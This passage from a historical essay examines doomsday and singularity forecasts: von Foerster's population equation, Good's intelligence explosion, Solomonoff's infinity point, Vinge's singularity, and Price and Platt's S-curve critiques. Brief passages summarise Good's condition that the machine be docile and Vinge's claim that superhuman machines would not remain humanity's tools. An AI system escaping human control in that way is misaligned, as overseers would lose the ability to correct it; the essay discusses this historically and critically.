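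If the newer estimates are right, the revolutions also disturbed the curve. Yakovenko found that population growth suddenly became about four times as fast around 1700, and attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels.

The assumption becomes very demanding near the end. In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner (1975) calculated that the earth could feed about 180 billion people if farmers irrigated all its land, planted it with wheat and wasted nothing. The 1960 formula passes that number a year before doomsday. Space would run out much later than food. The formula gives 205 billion people in January 2026, or about 3,900 per square mile of land, a density many suburbs exceed. People would not be down to a square yard each until about nine hours before doomsday.

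### A thermostat for people

Von Foerster and colleagues proposed avoiding the disaster they predicted with a "peoplo-stat", which would keep world population at a chosen level as a thermostat keeps a room at a chosen temperature. They argued that people now lived in surroundings shaped mostly by society, so they did not need to wait for famine or disease to stop population growth.

A population is constant when births equal deaths. Nobody wanted to shorten lives, so births had to fall. The authors calculated that the birth rate would have to drop to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. They thought finding a way to keep the population constant mattered more than the size at which it settled. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and to become harder every year as the gap between births and deaths widened.

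In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, says that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, since its growth rate can only rise as the population rises. But the paper ends by urging people to have fewer children, so von Foerster and his coauthors had considered the possibility and did not expect it to happen without a deliberate effort.

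They were vague about what that effort should involve. They mentioned other people's proposals for legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and an end to tax deductions. They added that someone had suggested space travel, and regretted only that nobody could give the travellers a permit to come back. Von Hoerner later examined emigration into space seriously and found that it could not solve the problem even with perfect technology.

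### The letters in *Science*

*Science* printed three letters about the paper in March 1961, followed by a reply from its authors. In June it published a letter from Ansley Coale, a demographer at Princeton, and a second reply spread over six pages, one more than the original paper. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* reports that Coale said most demographers had taken the paper as a joke and that the theory could not withstand scrutiny. The authors answered that their equation was meant to show that birth and death rates alone do not explain human population growth, though they might explain the growth of a fruit fly population. They also suggested that Coale get a physicist to help him if he was still confused.

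The reply does not rescue the formula, because cooperation cannot make a population grow faster than its birth rate. The growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, and cooperation can lower the death rate only to zero. Few countries have ever recorded more than about 5 births per 100 people a year, so even if nobody died, a population could hardly grow by more than 5 percent a year. The formula passes that rate in about 2007, with some 9 billion people alive and twenty years left before its doomsday date. Pregnancy sets an even firmer limit, since it takes about nine months. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula has the population doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

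This limit was as easy to calculate in 1960 as it is now. Until then, the growth rate had risen largely because fewer people died young. Early deaths could only fall so far, so their decline could not keep raising the growth rate, much as Stine's curve of life expectancy had to bend once nearly all children survived. An equation for total population alone cannot show this because it does not separate births from deaths, as demographers do.

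The argument continued in 1962, after the statistician Harold Dorn had surveyed world population growth for *Science*. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot wrote another letter in April, which Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists as "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection is the population that would follow from certain assumptions, such as women continuing to have three children each. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. If women have two children instead, a forecast that assumed three will be wrong, but the projection may still be calculated correctly.

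By that distinction, the 1960 paper is both a projection and a forecast. Its subtitle says population will approach infinity if it keeps growing as it had for two thousand years, which is a projection. But the text also says "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". Coale and Dorn had good reason to treat a sentence like that as a forecast, and to want evidence about future births and deaths that the formula could not supply.

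Some scientists outside demography were more impressed. Von Hoerner called the paper "very good" and repeated the calculation in a simpler form, with k = 1. He took the growth rate to be 5 × 10⁻¹² times the population, which was 3.73 billion in 1972. That gives a rate of about 1.9 percent a year. Dividing 1 by the rate gives 54 years, so doomsday again falls in 2026. He expected some drastic change within a few decades, not an infinite number of people. Humanity would either bring about the change with great effort or suffer it.

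Stuart Umpleby, a former student of von Foerster's, went further in a 1990 article titled "The Scientific Revolution in Demography", a title that seems too generous. Other critics complained that the formula had no model behind it. They had a point, since the idea of coalitions explains why growth might speed up but not why it should follow this particular curve.

### How much of it was a joke?

The exact day was a joke. Von Foerster was born on 13 November 1911, so doomsday fell on his 115th birthday. Cohen told Newsweek that the science did not support the date, because the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

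But the fitted result, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November, roughly between the 12th and the 16th when rounding is taken into account. A calculation would land that close to a given birthday by chance only about once in seventy times. Von Foerster may have been lucky, or he may have nudged the result, perhaps through his choice of estimates. According to a note to the paper, the authors left 1958 out of the fit, but the note gives no reason.

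Other passages are plainly comic. Von Foerster and colleagues ran the formula backwards "for fun" and found about 200,000 people a million years ago. They dated Adam, the first human being, to about 200 billion years ago, although the highest estimate they knew for the age of the universe was 24 billion years. They presumably saw that this counted against their formula, since they remarked that the formula's assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back.

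Von Foerster had performed magic in his youth. Umpleby told the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) that von Foerster lectured like a man pulling a rabbit out of a hat, leading an audience one way and then reaching a different conclusion. The paper has a similar structure. It opens as a dry account of biological populations, agrees with the optimists about food, and then concludes that overcrowding will kill everyone.

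The historian Alan MacEachern found in von Foerster's papers that the authors had originally planned for humanity to "choke" to death and later changed this to "squeezed" (*Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, 2026). They evidently took trouble over the joke. But when *Science* sent von Foerster a joking letter that it was about to print, he took it for an attack and wrote a withering answer, which he had to revise in a hurry once he learned that the letter was in jest.

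The defence of the paper through three rounds of letters suggests that it was more than a prank. Von Foerster also kept his interest in human demography, returning to it in 1966 with a report from his laboratory called *The Numbers of Man, Past and Future*. MacEachern is therefore mistaken in writing that he never wrote about the subject again after these defences.

Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had helped him early in his career. Rocha says it was a tongue-in-cheek way to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a society that can change its behaviour, and to urge people to act before the planet's limits forced them to. He is an admirer recalling this many years later. The call to act is plain in the paper, but the criticism of fixed-rule models is harder to find there,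 since the authors wrote that they had "considerable confidence" in extending the past for three more generations. They could have meant that ironically, but nothing in the passage indicates it.

Better evidence comes from Time, which reported within weeks in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population in 2026. He was using the equation to draw attention to his view that any population whose growth keeps accelerating is heading for trouble. This agrees with Rocha's second point and with the paper's last page. It also explains why he defended the curve so stubbornly while joking about the date, since he was serious about the acceleration and the call for birth control.

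Von Foerster left less evidence of whether he thought governments should force people to have fewer children. That November a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the paper in *Time*, wrote to him that women would soon solve the population problem if the law let them decide how many children to have. She was middle-aged, had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again against her wishes. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly and would use what little influence he had to support women's control over their own bodies. MacEachern finds the exchange compelling, and it suggests that von Foerster preferred free choice to compulsion. *Time*, however, reported that he, a father of three, considered heavy taxes on families with more than two children comparatively painless.

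## How did thinking machines enter the argument?

Stine did not say whether the brain-sized computers he expected by 1970 would think. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, had already argued that a clever enough machine could design a cleverer one, which could then design another. Because Good proposed a mechanism, his prediction doesn't depend on fitting a curve to past speeds or populations.

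### A lecture on perceptrons

Good had part of the idea by 1951, when he wrote in his *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being their superior once it could do its own programming.

On 17 December 1958 I. J. Good lectured at an IBM research laboratory in New York State, and the company printed the text as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Most of it concerns the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to tell shapes apart. At the end, Good argued that once engineers had a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur," he wrote. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people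 would no longer need to work. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Good also expected little warning. He thought an artificial brain would probably be of no real use until it was near a "critical size", much as a lump of uranium cannot explode below its critical mass. The world would then go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He favoured research on ordinary computers because he thought it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

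### The argument of 1965

Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which gives a definition and then the argument in a single sentence. The version below adds the steps he left out.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
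3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Each new machine can do the same in its turn, with gains large enough and rounds short enough for progress to run away.
5. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence will be left far behind.

Hardly anyone would dispute premise 2. Premise 3 is reasonable, since a machine that designs far better than the people who made it should be able to improve on their work. The part of the conclusion about people being left behind is true by definition, because an ultraintelligent machine surpasses them before it designs anything. The explosion depends on premise 4, which Good never states. He says that the machine could design better machines, then concludes that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

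Good did defend premise 1. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had thought that a machine with the mind of the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than one with the mind of an ordinary baby. He gave no calculation for either estimate.

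The argument does not depend on continued growth in population or top speeds. But it gives no date, and it does not specify how much each round of redesign would gain or how long it would take.

### Rounds that shorten and rounds that lengthen

Suppose each redesign doubles a machine's ability as a designer, so it can do the same work in half the time. If the first redesign takes two years and each one requires the same amount of work, the redesigns take two years, one year, six months and so on, and all of them fit within four years.

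But the easy improvements may come first. If each redesign takes twice as much work as the one before, the extra work cancels out the extra ability and every round lasts two years. If it takes three times as much, each round lasts 50% longer than the one before, so the rounds take two years, then three, then four and a half. The last three columns of the table show the total years passed in each case.

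| Redesigns completed | Ability (start = 1) | Work stays the same | Work doubles each round | Work triples each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.9 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 20 | 227 |

If each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last, growth is hyperbolic and reaches a singularity at year four. If each takes twice as much work as the last, growth is exponential. If each takes three times as much, the machines keep improving forever without a runaway, and the tenth doubling alone takes 77 years.

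The hyperbolic case also has to fail before year four, since the twentieth redesign would take two minutes and nobody can build a new computer that fast. But this objection is less reassuring for machines than it was for population, because machines that stopped improving after ten rounds would still have become a thousand times better in under four years.

The gains may also shrink. If the first redesign improves the machine by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent, and so on, every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. The first three premises can therefore be true without an explosion.

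Good came closest to this problem in 1962, when he admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In a note, he suggested that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can be too large. He preferred other explanations of why people are not cleverer, such as that a bigger head would make them top-heavy, and thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. If there was one, he thought specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it. But runaway growth can fail even without a ceiling, as the last column shows. To know which column applied, Good would have needed to observe machines doing research on machines, which happens today but did not happen in the 1960s.

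### The dates pass

In the 1958 lecture, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he estimated 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, plus or minus ten years, according to Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). His expected date had moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970. He still took the danger seriously enough to propose an association for dealing with it, in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970).

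Other researchers had been hopeful too. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. But Muehlhauser finds that later writers have exaggerated the optimism of the period. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42 percent thought it would take more than 50.

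The programs of the 1960s worked on carefully simplified problems but did poorly on anything larger. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticised their methods in 1965, and Muehlhauser, who expected to find the critique weak, judges it largely correct. The American government cancelled its funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966. The British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities after a critical report by James Lighthill. Few experts then discussed human-level machines as a prospect for the coming decades. A collection that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual forecasts of such machines from 1971 to 1992, though it omits at least one, which Ray Solomonoff made in 1985.

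None of this refuted the intelligence explosion. Demographers can check a population formula against the next census, but Good had not predicted a growth curve, and nobody could measure how quickly a second machine would follow the first until somebody had built the first. The missed dates show that he badly underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but they are not evidence for or against premise 4.

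### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, supplied the equations that Good had left out. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined that computers had already reached human ability in computer science, and asked what would happen as people bought more of them. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, with the human community equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Then

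dc/dt = Rx,

where R is yearly spending. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. More researchers also make computers cheaper faster:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The left side is the growth rate of x, and A is a constant. Computing power per dollar was then doubling about every four years with human researchers alone, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and gives x in terms of c. Putting that back into the first equation gives

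dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, the c² term outweighs the other terms, and the community's growth rate is proportional to the square of its size. Von Foerster's population equation has almost exactly this form, because his k was close to 1. Solomonoff had in effect replaced people with artificial computer scientists, whose numbers are not limited by the pace of human reproduction.

Any positive spending leads to infinity. Solomonoff calculated that reaching it would take 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Solving the equation exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Spending a hundred times less therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

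To find a calendar date, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. At the current rate of progress, the price of all ten thousand would fall a thousandfold in 40 years, to $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R equal to 0.1 and put the "infinity point" about 11 years later, in 2036.

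Solomonoff was more cautious about his infinity than Stine had been. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Even that would be like giving people relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year.

He thought the weakest part was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that technologies not yet discovered would continue the trend, much as Stine had trusted that the next vehicle would come along.

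The equations also assume that research never gets harder, because a community of a given size always raises x by the same percentage per year. If each doubling of x instead took twice as much research as the last, the infinity would disappear and growth would be exponential, as in the middle case of the table. Solomonoff gave no evidence against this possibility. In an afterthought, he argued that a large machine would be more productive than the same computing power divided among separate minds, since its parts could share everything they knew. That would speed up growth, but he did not estimate by how much.

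The 2036 date also covers only hardware. To build the first human-level machine, researchers needed a general theory of problem solving, which he called the most critical bottleneck. He thought developing that theory might take anywhere from one to fifty years.

### Vinge and the present meaning of "singularity"

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He had realised that if people built a machine as intelligent as themselves, further inventions would soon come from something other than people, and nobody could know what those inventions would be.

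In a short article in *Omni* in January 1983, Vinge treated this partly as a novelist's problem. Heinlein had used a rising curve of progress to decide what to put in his stories, but Vinge found that the curve now made them impossible to write. To set a story more than a century ahead, an author needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible. Vinge gave no date except "soon".

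Vinge gave dates ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been promising such things for thirty years. To prevent his own deadline from being repeatedly postponed, Vinge added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

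Vinge saw four ways the singularity might happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become closely joined to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended on better hardware, and he based his dates largely on its steady progress. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain between 2002 and 2032, which is nearly the same as Vinge's range. Vinge admitted that the software would probably take longer, with many false starts.

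A trend curve came back into the argument, but Vinge used it only to date the first superhuman machine, a smaller role than Stine had given it. For what would follow, he relied on Good's mechanism, which he quoted. He had only an analogy to suggest how fast it would happen. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such tests faster still might leave people as far behind as people have left animals. He called the result "an exponential runaway", but he expected each new intelligence to arrive on a shorter time scale than the last, which would be faster than exponential growth.

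Vinge disagreed with Good about control. Good had called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge answered that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also didn't think governments could prevent such machines, because any country that banned an advance in automation would let another country get it first. Von Neumann had been almost as pessimistic about banning dangerous technology.

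Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the singularity, and he thought von Neumann had still been talking about ordinary progress. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he said he used the word because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Since then, people have usually used "singularity" to combine this idea of an unknowable future with Good's idea of self-improving machines.

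Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off early in the 2000s because designers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing the next generation. Premise 4 would then fail, because the work would grow faster than the ability to do it. Individual processors largely stopped getting faster in the mid-2000s, but engineers kept raising total performance by running many of them in parallel.

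## Why did critics in the 1960s expect the curves to flatten?

Vinge admitted in 1993 that computer hardware might level off. Thirty years earlier, two scientists had predicted the same for nearly every rising curve of the time. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, made the argument about the growth of science. John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, extended it to travel, weapons, computers and population. If they were right, forecasters like Stine had mistaken the steep middle of an S-curve for growth that would keep accelerating.

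### Price's scientific doomsday

Price began by counting scientific journals. He reported that their number had doubled about every fifteen years since the middle of the seventeenth century, in passages of his 1961 book quoted in The Portal Wiki's *Science Since Babylon*. At that rate, the number grows tenfold in fifty years and a millionfold in three hundred. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), Price put the doubling time for papers and scientists at 10 to 15 years, depending on the field and the country.

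This growth is exponential, so it has no singular date. It does explain the often-quoted figure that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. If a scientist's life after training covers three doubling periods, seven-eighths of all scientists are alive at any moment. The same was true in 1860, so the figure doesn't show that the present is special.

Price thought citations explained the constant growth rate. The average paper receives one citation a year, and a new paper cites about twelve old ones, so one new paper appears each year for every twelve existing ones, which is growth of about 8 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but it would hold whatever caused the growth, because every reference one paper gives is a citation another receives. If scientists wrote half as many new papers, old papers would get half as many citations.

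Price's argument against continued growth was stronger. Science had already grown 100,000-fold, and another hundredfold increase would give "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog", he wrote in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963; quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*). That increase would take only six or seven doublings, so he put this "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. He concluded that growth had to slow down whether or not anyone tried to slow it, whereas von Foerster had used an impossible population as a warning.

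Critics expected money for research to run out before the supply of scientists did. According to a June 1963 review in The New York Review of Books, Price found that the number of good scientists rises only as the square root of the total number of scientists, while the cost of research rises as the square of the total. Tripling the number of good scientists would take nine times as many scientists and 81 times as much money. The United States already spent about 2 percent of its output on research and development, so spending 81 times as much would have exceeded its entire output.

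None of this proves that science was near the middle of its S-curve in 1963. Price based that claim on signs of strain, such as the competition for recruits and a literature that nobody could keep up with. By 1965 he also had figures for growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries, which had fallen further and further below the old trend since about 1950.

Price's rule for the timing was that the change from free growth to saturation takes about three of the original doubling periods, however high the ceiling is. The logistic equation supports this, since a quantity on an S-curve climbs from a quarter of its ceiling to three-quarters in about 3.2 doubling times. Counted from 1950, the rule put the end of free growth in the leading countries between 1980 and 1995. Price expected world science to keep doubling at its usual rate for longer, because poorer countries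 were still catching up.

### What happened to science

Thirty years later, the physicist David Goodstein checked the prediction in *The Big Crunch* (1994). He extended Price's line to 2000 and got a million journals, whereas the real number was about 40,000. The comparison is unfair, because Price's line counted every journal ever founded, and most of those had ceased publication. Price's working figure for journals still being published in 1965 was 30,000. Doubling every fifteen years would have made that about 150,000 by 2000, nearly four times the real number, so Price was still right that the trend would break.

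Goodstein's other example, physics doctorates, is clearer. American universities awarded about 10 a year in 1900, 100 in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970. Had that trend continued, they would have awarded about 10,000 a year by the 1990s, but growth "stopped cold" around 1970. It stopped earlier than Price's rule implied, and much more suddenly than on an S-curve, where growth slows gradually. *Publication growth in science* notes that researchers have proposed several other models since Price's, and that none has won general acceptance.

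World science kept growing, as Price expected. Databases now add several million papers a year, several times as many as in 1970, and China publishes more than the United States. Price had written in 1965 that no great country would again have anything close to a majority of the world's science.

### Platt's single transition

Platt extended Price's argument about research spending to almost everything. In *The Step to Man* (*Science*, 6 August 1965), he argued that people were living through "a unique transitional crisis, like adolescence", rather than the start of endless acceleration. Price had used the same comparison, writing that science might be leaving its "adolescent stage" (quoted in The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth*). Platt also compared the period to a shock front, the thin layer of air around a supersonic aircraft in which pressure and temperature jump. Behind the front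 they stay high, but the buffeting stops. He thought humanity would be through the transition in 30 or 40 years, if it survived.

He claimed that many technical measures would soon reach a limit, and that even where they kept rising, further gains would change people's lives much less than earlier ones had. He exempted scientific knowledge and biological technology, which he expected to develop indefinitely, and he allowed that new fields of exponential progress might appear "again and again".

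Four of his examples come with numbers that make the first claim easy to check.

| Measure | Growth that Platt described | Growth since 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of particle beams | 100,000-fold in 35 years | About 140-fold by 2022 |
| Computer performance | 100,000-fold in 20 years | About 600-fold by 1985, more than 500 billion-fold by 2024 |
| Top speed of a person | From about 65 to 17,000 mph in a century | Less than 1.5-fold |
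| Largest bomb | A million-fold in about a decade | None |

### Accelerators and computers

Physicists use accelerators to smash particles together. The energy of the largest machines had risen tenfold every seven years, from 500,000 electron volts in the late 1920s to a planned 50 billion. Platt reported that the cost made many people doubt that energies could rise another 100,000-fold in the next 35 years. A machine of 1,000 billion electron volts might need international funding and ten years' work by thousands of physicists and engineers.

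The doubters were right about beam energy. The best machine in 2000, near Chicago, gave its particles about 900 billion electron volts, only 18 times the 50 billion planned in 1965. But physicists had meanwhile switched from hitting fixed targets to colliding two beams head-on. When a beam hits a fixed target, most of its energy goes into pushing the debris forward, whereas two beams that meet head-on waste almost none. A fixed-target machine would have needed a beam about 35,000 times as energetic as the one planned in 1965 to match the Chicago machine's collisions. Measured by this equivalent beam energy, the old trend very nearly continued to the end of the century, thanks to the kind of successor technology Stine trusted in.

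Money did become the limit later. The American Congress cancelled a much larger collider in 1993 because of its cost, and European physicists built the Large Hadron Collider, which holds the current energy record, with help from much of the world. To match its collisions, a fixed-target beam would need about two million times the energy of the one planned in 1965. If the old trend had continued, that factor would now be more than a hundred million.

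Platt was also right about research budgets in general. *Towards a Science of Science* (1966) put American spending on research and development at 3.2 percent of national product in 1965, after thirteen years of growth at 13 percent a year. If spending had kept growing at that rate while the economy grew by 6 percent a year in money terms, it would have equaled the entire national product by about 2019. Platt guessed that the share would settle not far above 3 percent, and in the early 2020s it was about 3.5 percent.

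His forecast for computers was much less accurate. He estimated that they had improved by a factor of about 100,000 in twenty years, and gave the example of a student who spent two years on a calculation with a desk machine. Five years later, an electronic computer repeated it in 14 minutes. Designers told him that another factor of 10 or 100 was in sight, but they did not seem to expect another 100,000 in the next twenty years. He thought computers were close to a limit because signals between their parts cannot travel faster than light.

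The doubt about a 100,000-fold increase in speed was justified for those twenty years. The fastest computer of 1965 did about three million operations a second, and the fastest of 1985 did about two billion, some 600 times as many. But this increase exceeded the factor of 100 that the designers foresaw. Speeds reached 100,000 times the 1965 level in about 1996 and continued to rise.

The speed of light did limit how fast a machine of a given size could run. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a machine whose signals must cross a large cabinet at every step is slow. Engineers shrank the parts until the signals only had to cross a chip, and later ran thousands of chips at once.

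Platt's second claim was also wrong about computers. He wrote that they were already an integral part of science, business and government, and that it was hard to see how even a dramatic extension of their powers could change ways of life as much again. At the time, almost nobody outside a large institution had used a computer. Platt foresaw "great developments" in machines that learn and recognise patterns, but didn't expect them to matter as much as the computers of 1965 already did.

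### The end of the speed curve

Platt called the question of how long travel could keep accelerating an easy one, "because it is finished". Above about 100 mph people leave the ground and fly, and at about 17,000 mph they stop flying and go into orbit. A jet could already reach almost any point on earth in less than a day, and he thought that cutting this to six hours, or to one, would never make as much difference as the step from sailing ships to jets.

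The crew of Apollo 10 set the current human speed record on the way back from the Moon in May 1969. NASA gives their speed on entering the atmosphere as 24,791 mph, and Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed achieved by humans* gives 24,816 mph. Artemis II, the first crewed flight around the Moon since 1972, fell just short, reaching about 24,664 mph on its return in April 2026, according to Ars Technica's *The fastest humans in the galaxy just got a spiffy patch* (2026). The two missions' speeds are close because a capsule falling to Earth from the distance of the Moon arrives at nearly escape velocity, about 25,000 mph. To go much faster, a crew would have to return from another planet or carry fuel to speed up.

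Uncrewed craft have gone much faster. IFLScience's *Artemis II Was Expected To Break Several Records* reports that the Parker Solar Probe reached 394,736 mph, a speed it has since exceeded. But the probe owes most of this speed to the sun's gravity, and adding it to a curve of passenger transport would repeat Stine's mistake with Sputnik.

Platt also expected the next 10 or 20 years to settle how much of the solar system people could reach for centuries afterwards. His prediction has held for 61 years. NASA's *Artemis II Return to Earth* records that the mission broke the distance record Apollo 13 set in 1970, but the margin was less than 2 percent.

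The speed curve became most famous just after it stopped rising. In *Future Shock* (1970), the American journalist Alvin Toffler argued that change was coming faster than people could bear. He traced top speed from a camel caravan at 8 mph in 6000 BC, through the first 100-mph locomotive in the 1880s, to astronauts at 18,000 mph. He wrote that on a graph, the last generation's progress "would leap vertically off the page". He also cited the fifteen-year doubling of scientific journals as evidence of acceleration, although Price had used the same figure to argue that growth was about to slow.

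Toffler did propose a mechanism. Each new machine can combine with the existing ones, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of machines, and new ideas also reach the market sooner than they used to. For the second point he cited a study of household appliances, which found that those introduced before 1920 took 34 years on average to reach peak production, while those from 1939 to 1959 took only eight. But *Future Shock* came out in 1970, when an appliance introduced in 1955 could not yet have taken 34 years to peak. Production of any slower appliances in the later group would still have been rising, so the eight-year average may partly reflect when the study ended.

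The anthropologist David Graeber pointed out in *Of Flying Cars and the Declining Rate of Profit* (2012) how badly Toffler had timed his argument. He observed that no one had travelled faster since Apollo 10, and that commercial flight had even slowed down after airlines gave up Concorde in 2003. The futurist Andrew Curry, in Resilience's *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (2020), adds that Toffler compared vehicles that were never comparable and mistook the fastest part of an S-curve for a new normal.

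Graeber overstated the halt. He wrote that papers, books and patents also began to level off around 1970, but American patent grants have more than quadrupled since then. He also complained that nobody had built a computer that could hold an interesting conversation, but ten years later millions of people were talking to one.

Graeber explained the halt differently from Platt. He thought that governments and companies had moved money from rockets and robots to information and medical technology, partly because these threatened existing authority less. If he was right, people chose the plateau and could choose to leave it. The two explanations are compatible, since Platt had already named money as the limit on accelerators, but Graeber's works less well for jet travel, because Concorde flew for 27 years and few people would pay the fare.

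### Bombs, signals and germs

Platt was also right about weapons. The largest conventional bomb of the early 1940s had the force of 20 tons of TNT, the Hiroshima bomb 20,000 tons, and the hydrogen bombs of the 1950s 20 million. He predicted that armies would stop there because larger bombs waste their power. The area a bomb flattens grows only as about the two-thirds power of its energy, so ten one-megaton bombs destroy roughly twice as much as a single ten-megaton bomb. Nobody has exploded a bigger bomb than the one the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and most warheads today are far smaller.

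His prediction about nuclear war was less accurate. He quoted estimates that humanity had an even chance of destroying itself within 10 to 20 years, and concluded that within a few decades there would be either a catastrophe or firm control. Neither has happened. On those estimates, the chance of surviving from 1965 to 2026 was between 1 and 12 percent, so either the risk was lower than he feared, or it fell, or people have been lucky. The S-curve also leaves out the possibility that a danger persists for generations without being resolved.

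In communications, Platt thought little remained to be done except extend the networks, because television could already cross an ocean in under two seconds. That delay has hardly mattered since, but capacity kept growing. The first commercial satellite over the Atlantic, launched that April, could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel, while a modern undersea cable carries hundreds of trillions of bits a second. Extending the networks to billions of people, at almost no cost per message, also changed daily life far more than he expected.

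He was wrong about the plateau for disease. He wrote that malaria, syphilis, tuberculosis and polio had been "essentially wiped out". Polio is nearly gone, but tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year and malaria about 600,000. AIDS, which doctors first noticed in 1981, has killed more than 40 million.

Platt calculated that the world's population would grow from 3 billion in 1965 to 6 billion by 2000, which was almost exactly right, and to 50 billion by 2120 if nothing changed. He was more hopeful than von Foerster, because he thought the pill and the intrauterine coil had made it possible for population to level off within 40 years.

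### How much room was left?

Price and Platt were right that no quantity can double for ever in a finite world. The limit sets a latest date for the end of growth, but that date depends surprisingly little on the limit's exact size. If a quantity doubles every T years and can still grow by a factor F, the time left is T times the number of doublings in F. Platt noted that if the earth could feed twice as many people as he assumed, starvation would come only 40 years later, and if four times as many, 80 years later.

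The calculation's accuracy depends on F, and for computers F was too low by a factor of billions. The designers thought there was room for a 100-fold improvement, which is between six and seven doublings. Over the next 59 years there were 39 doublings, or one every eighteen months. No one could have predicted this from the shape of the curve in 1965, because the early part of an S-curve doesn't show where the ceiling is.

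A visible slowdown may mean the end of growth or only the limit of one technology, because a new technology may take over, as Stine had argued. Price accepted that this could happen. The *New York Review* describes his idea of "escalation", in which a new curve starts from the ceiling of the old one, as when the founding of universities picked up again at the end of the Middle Ages.

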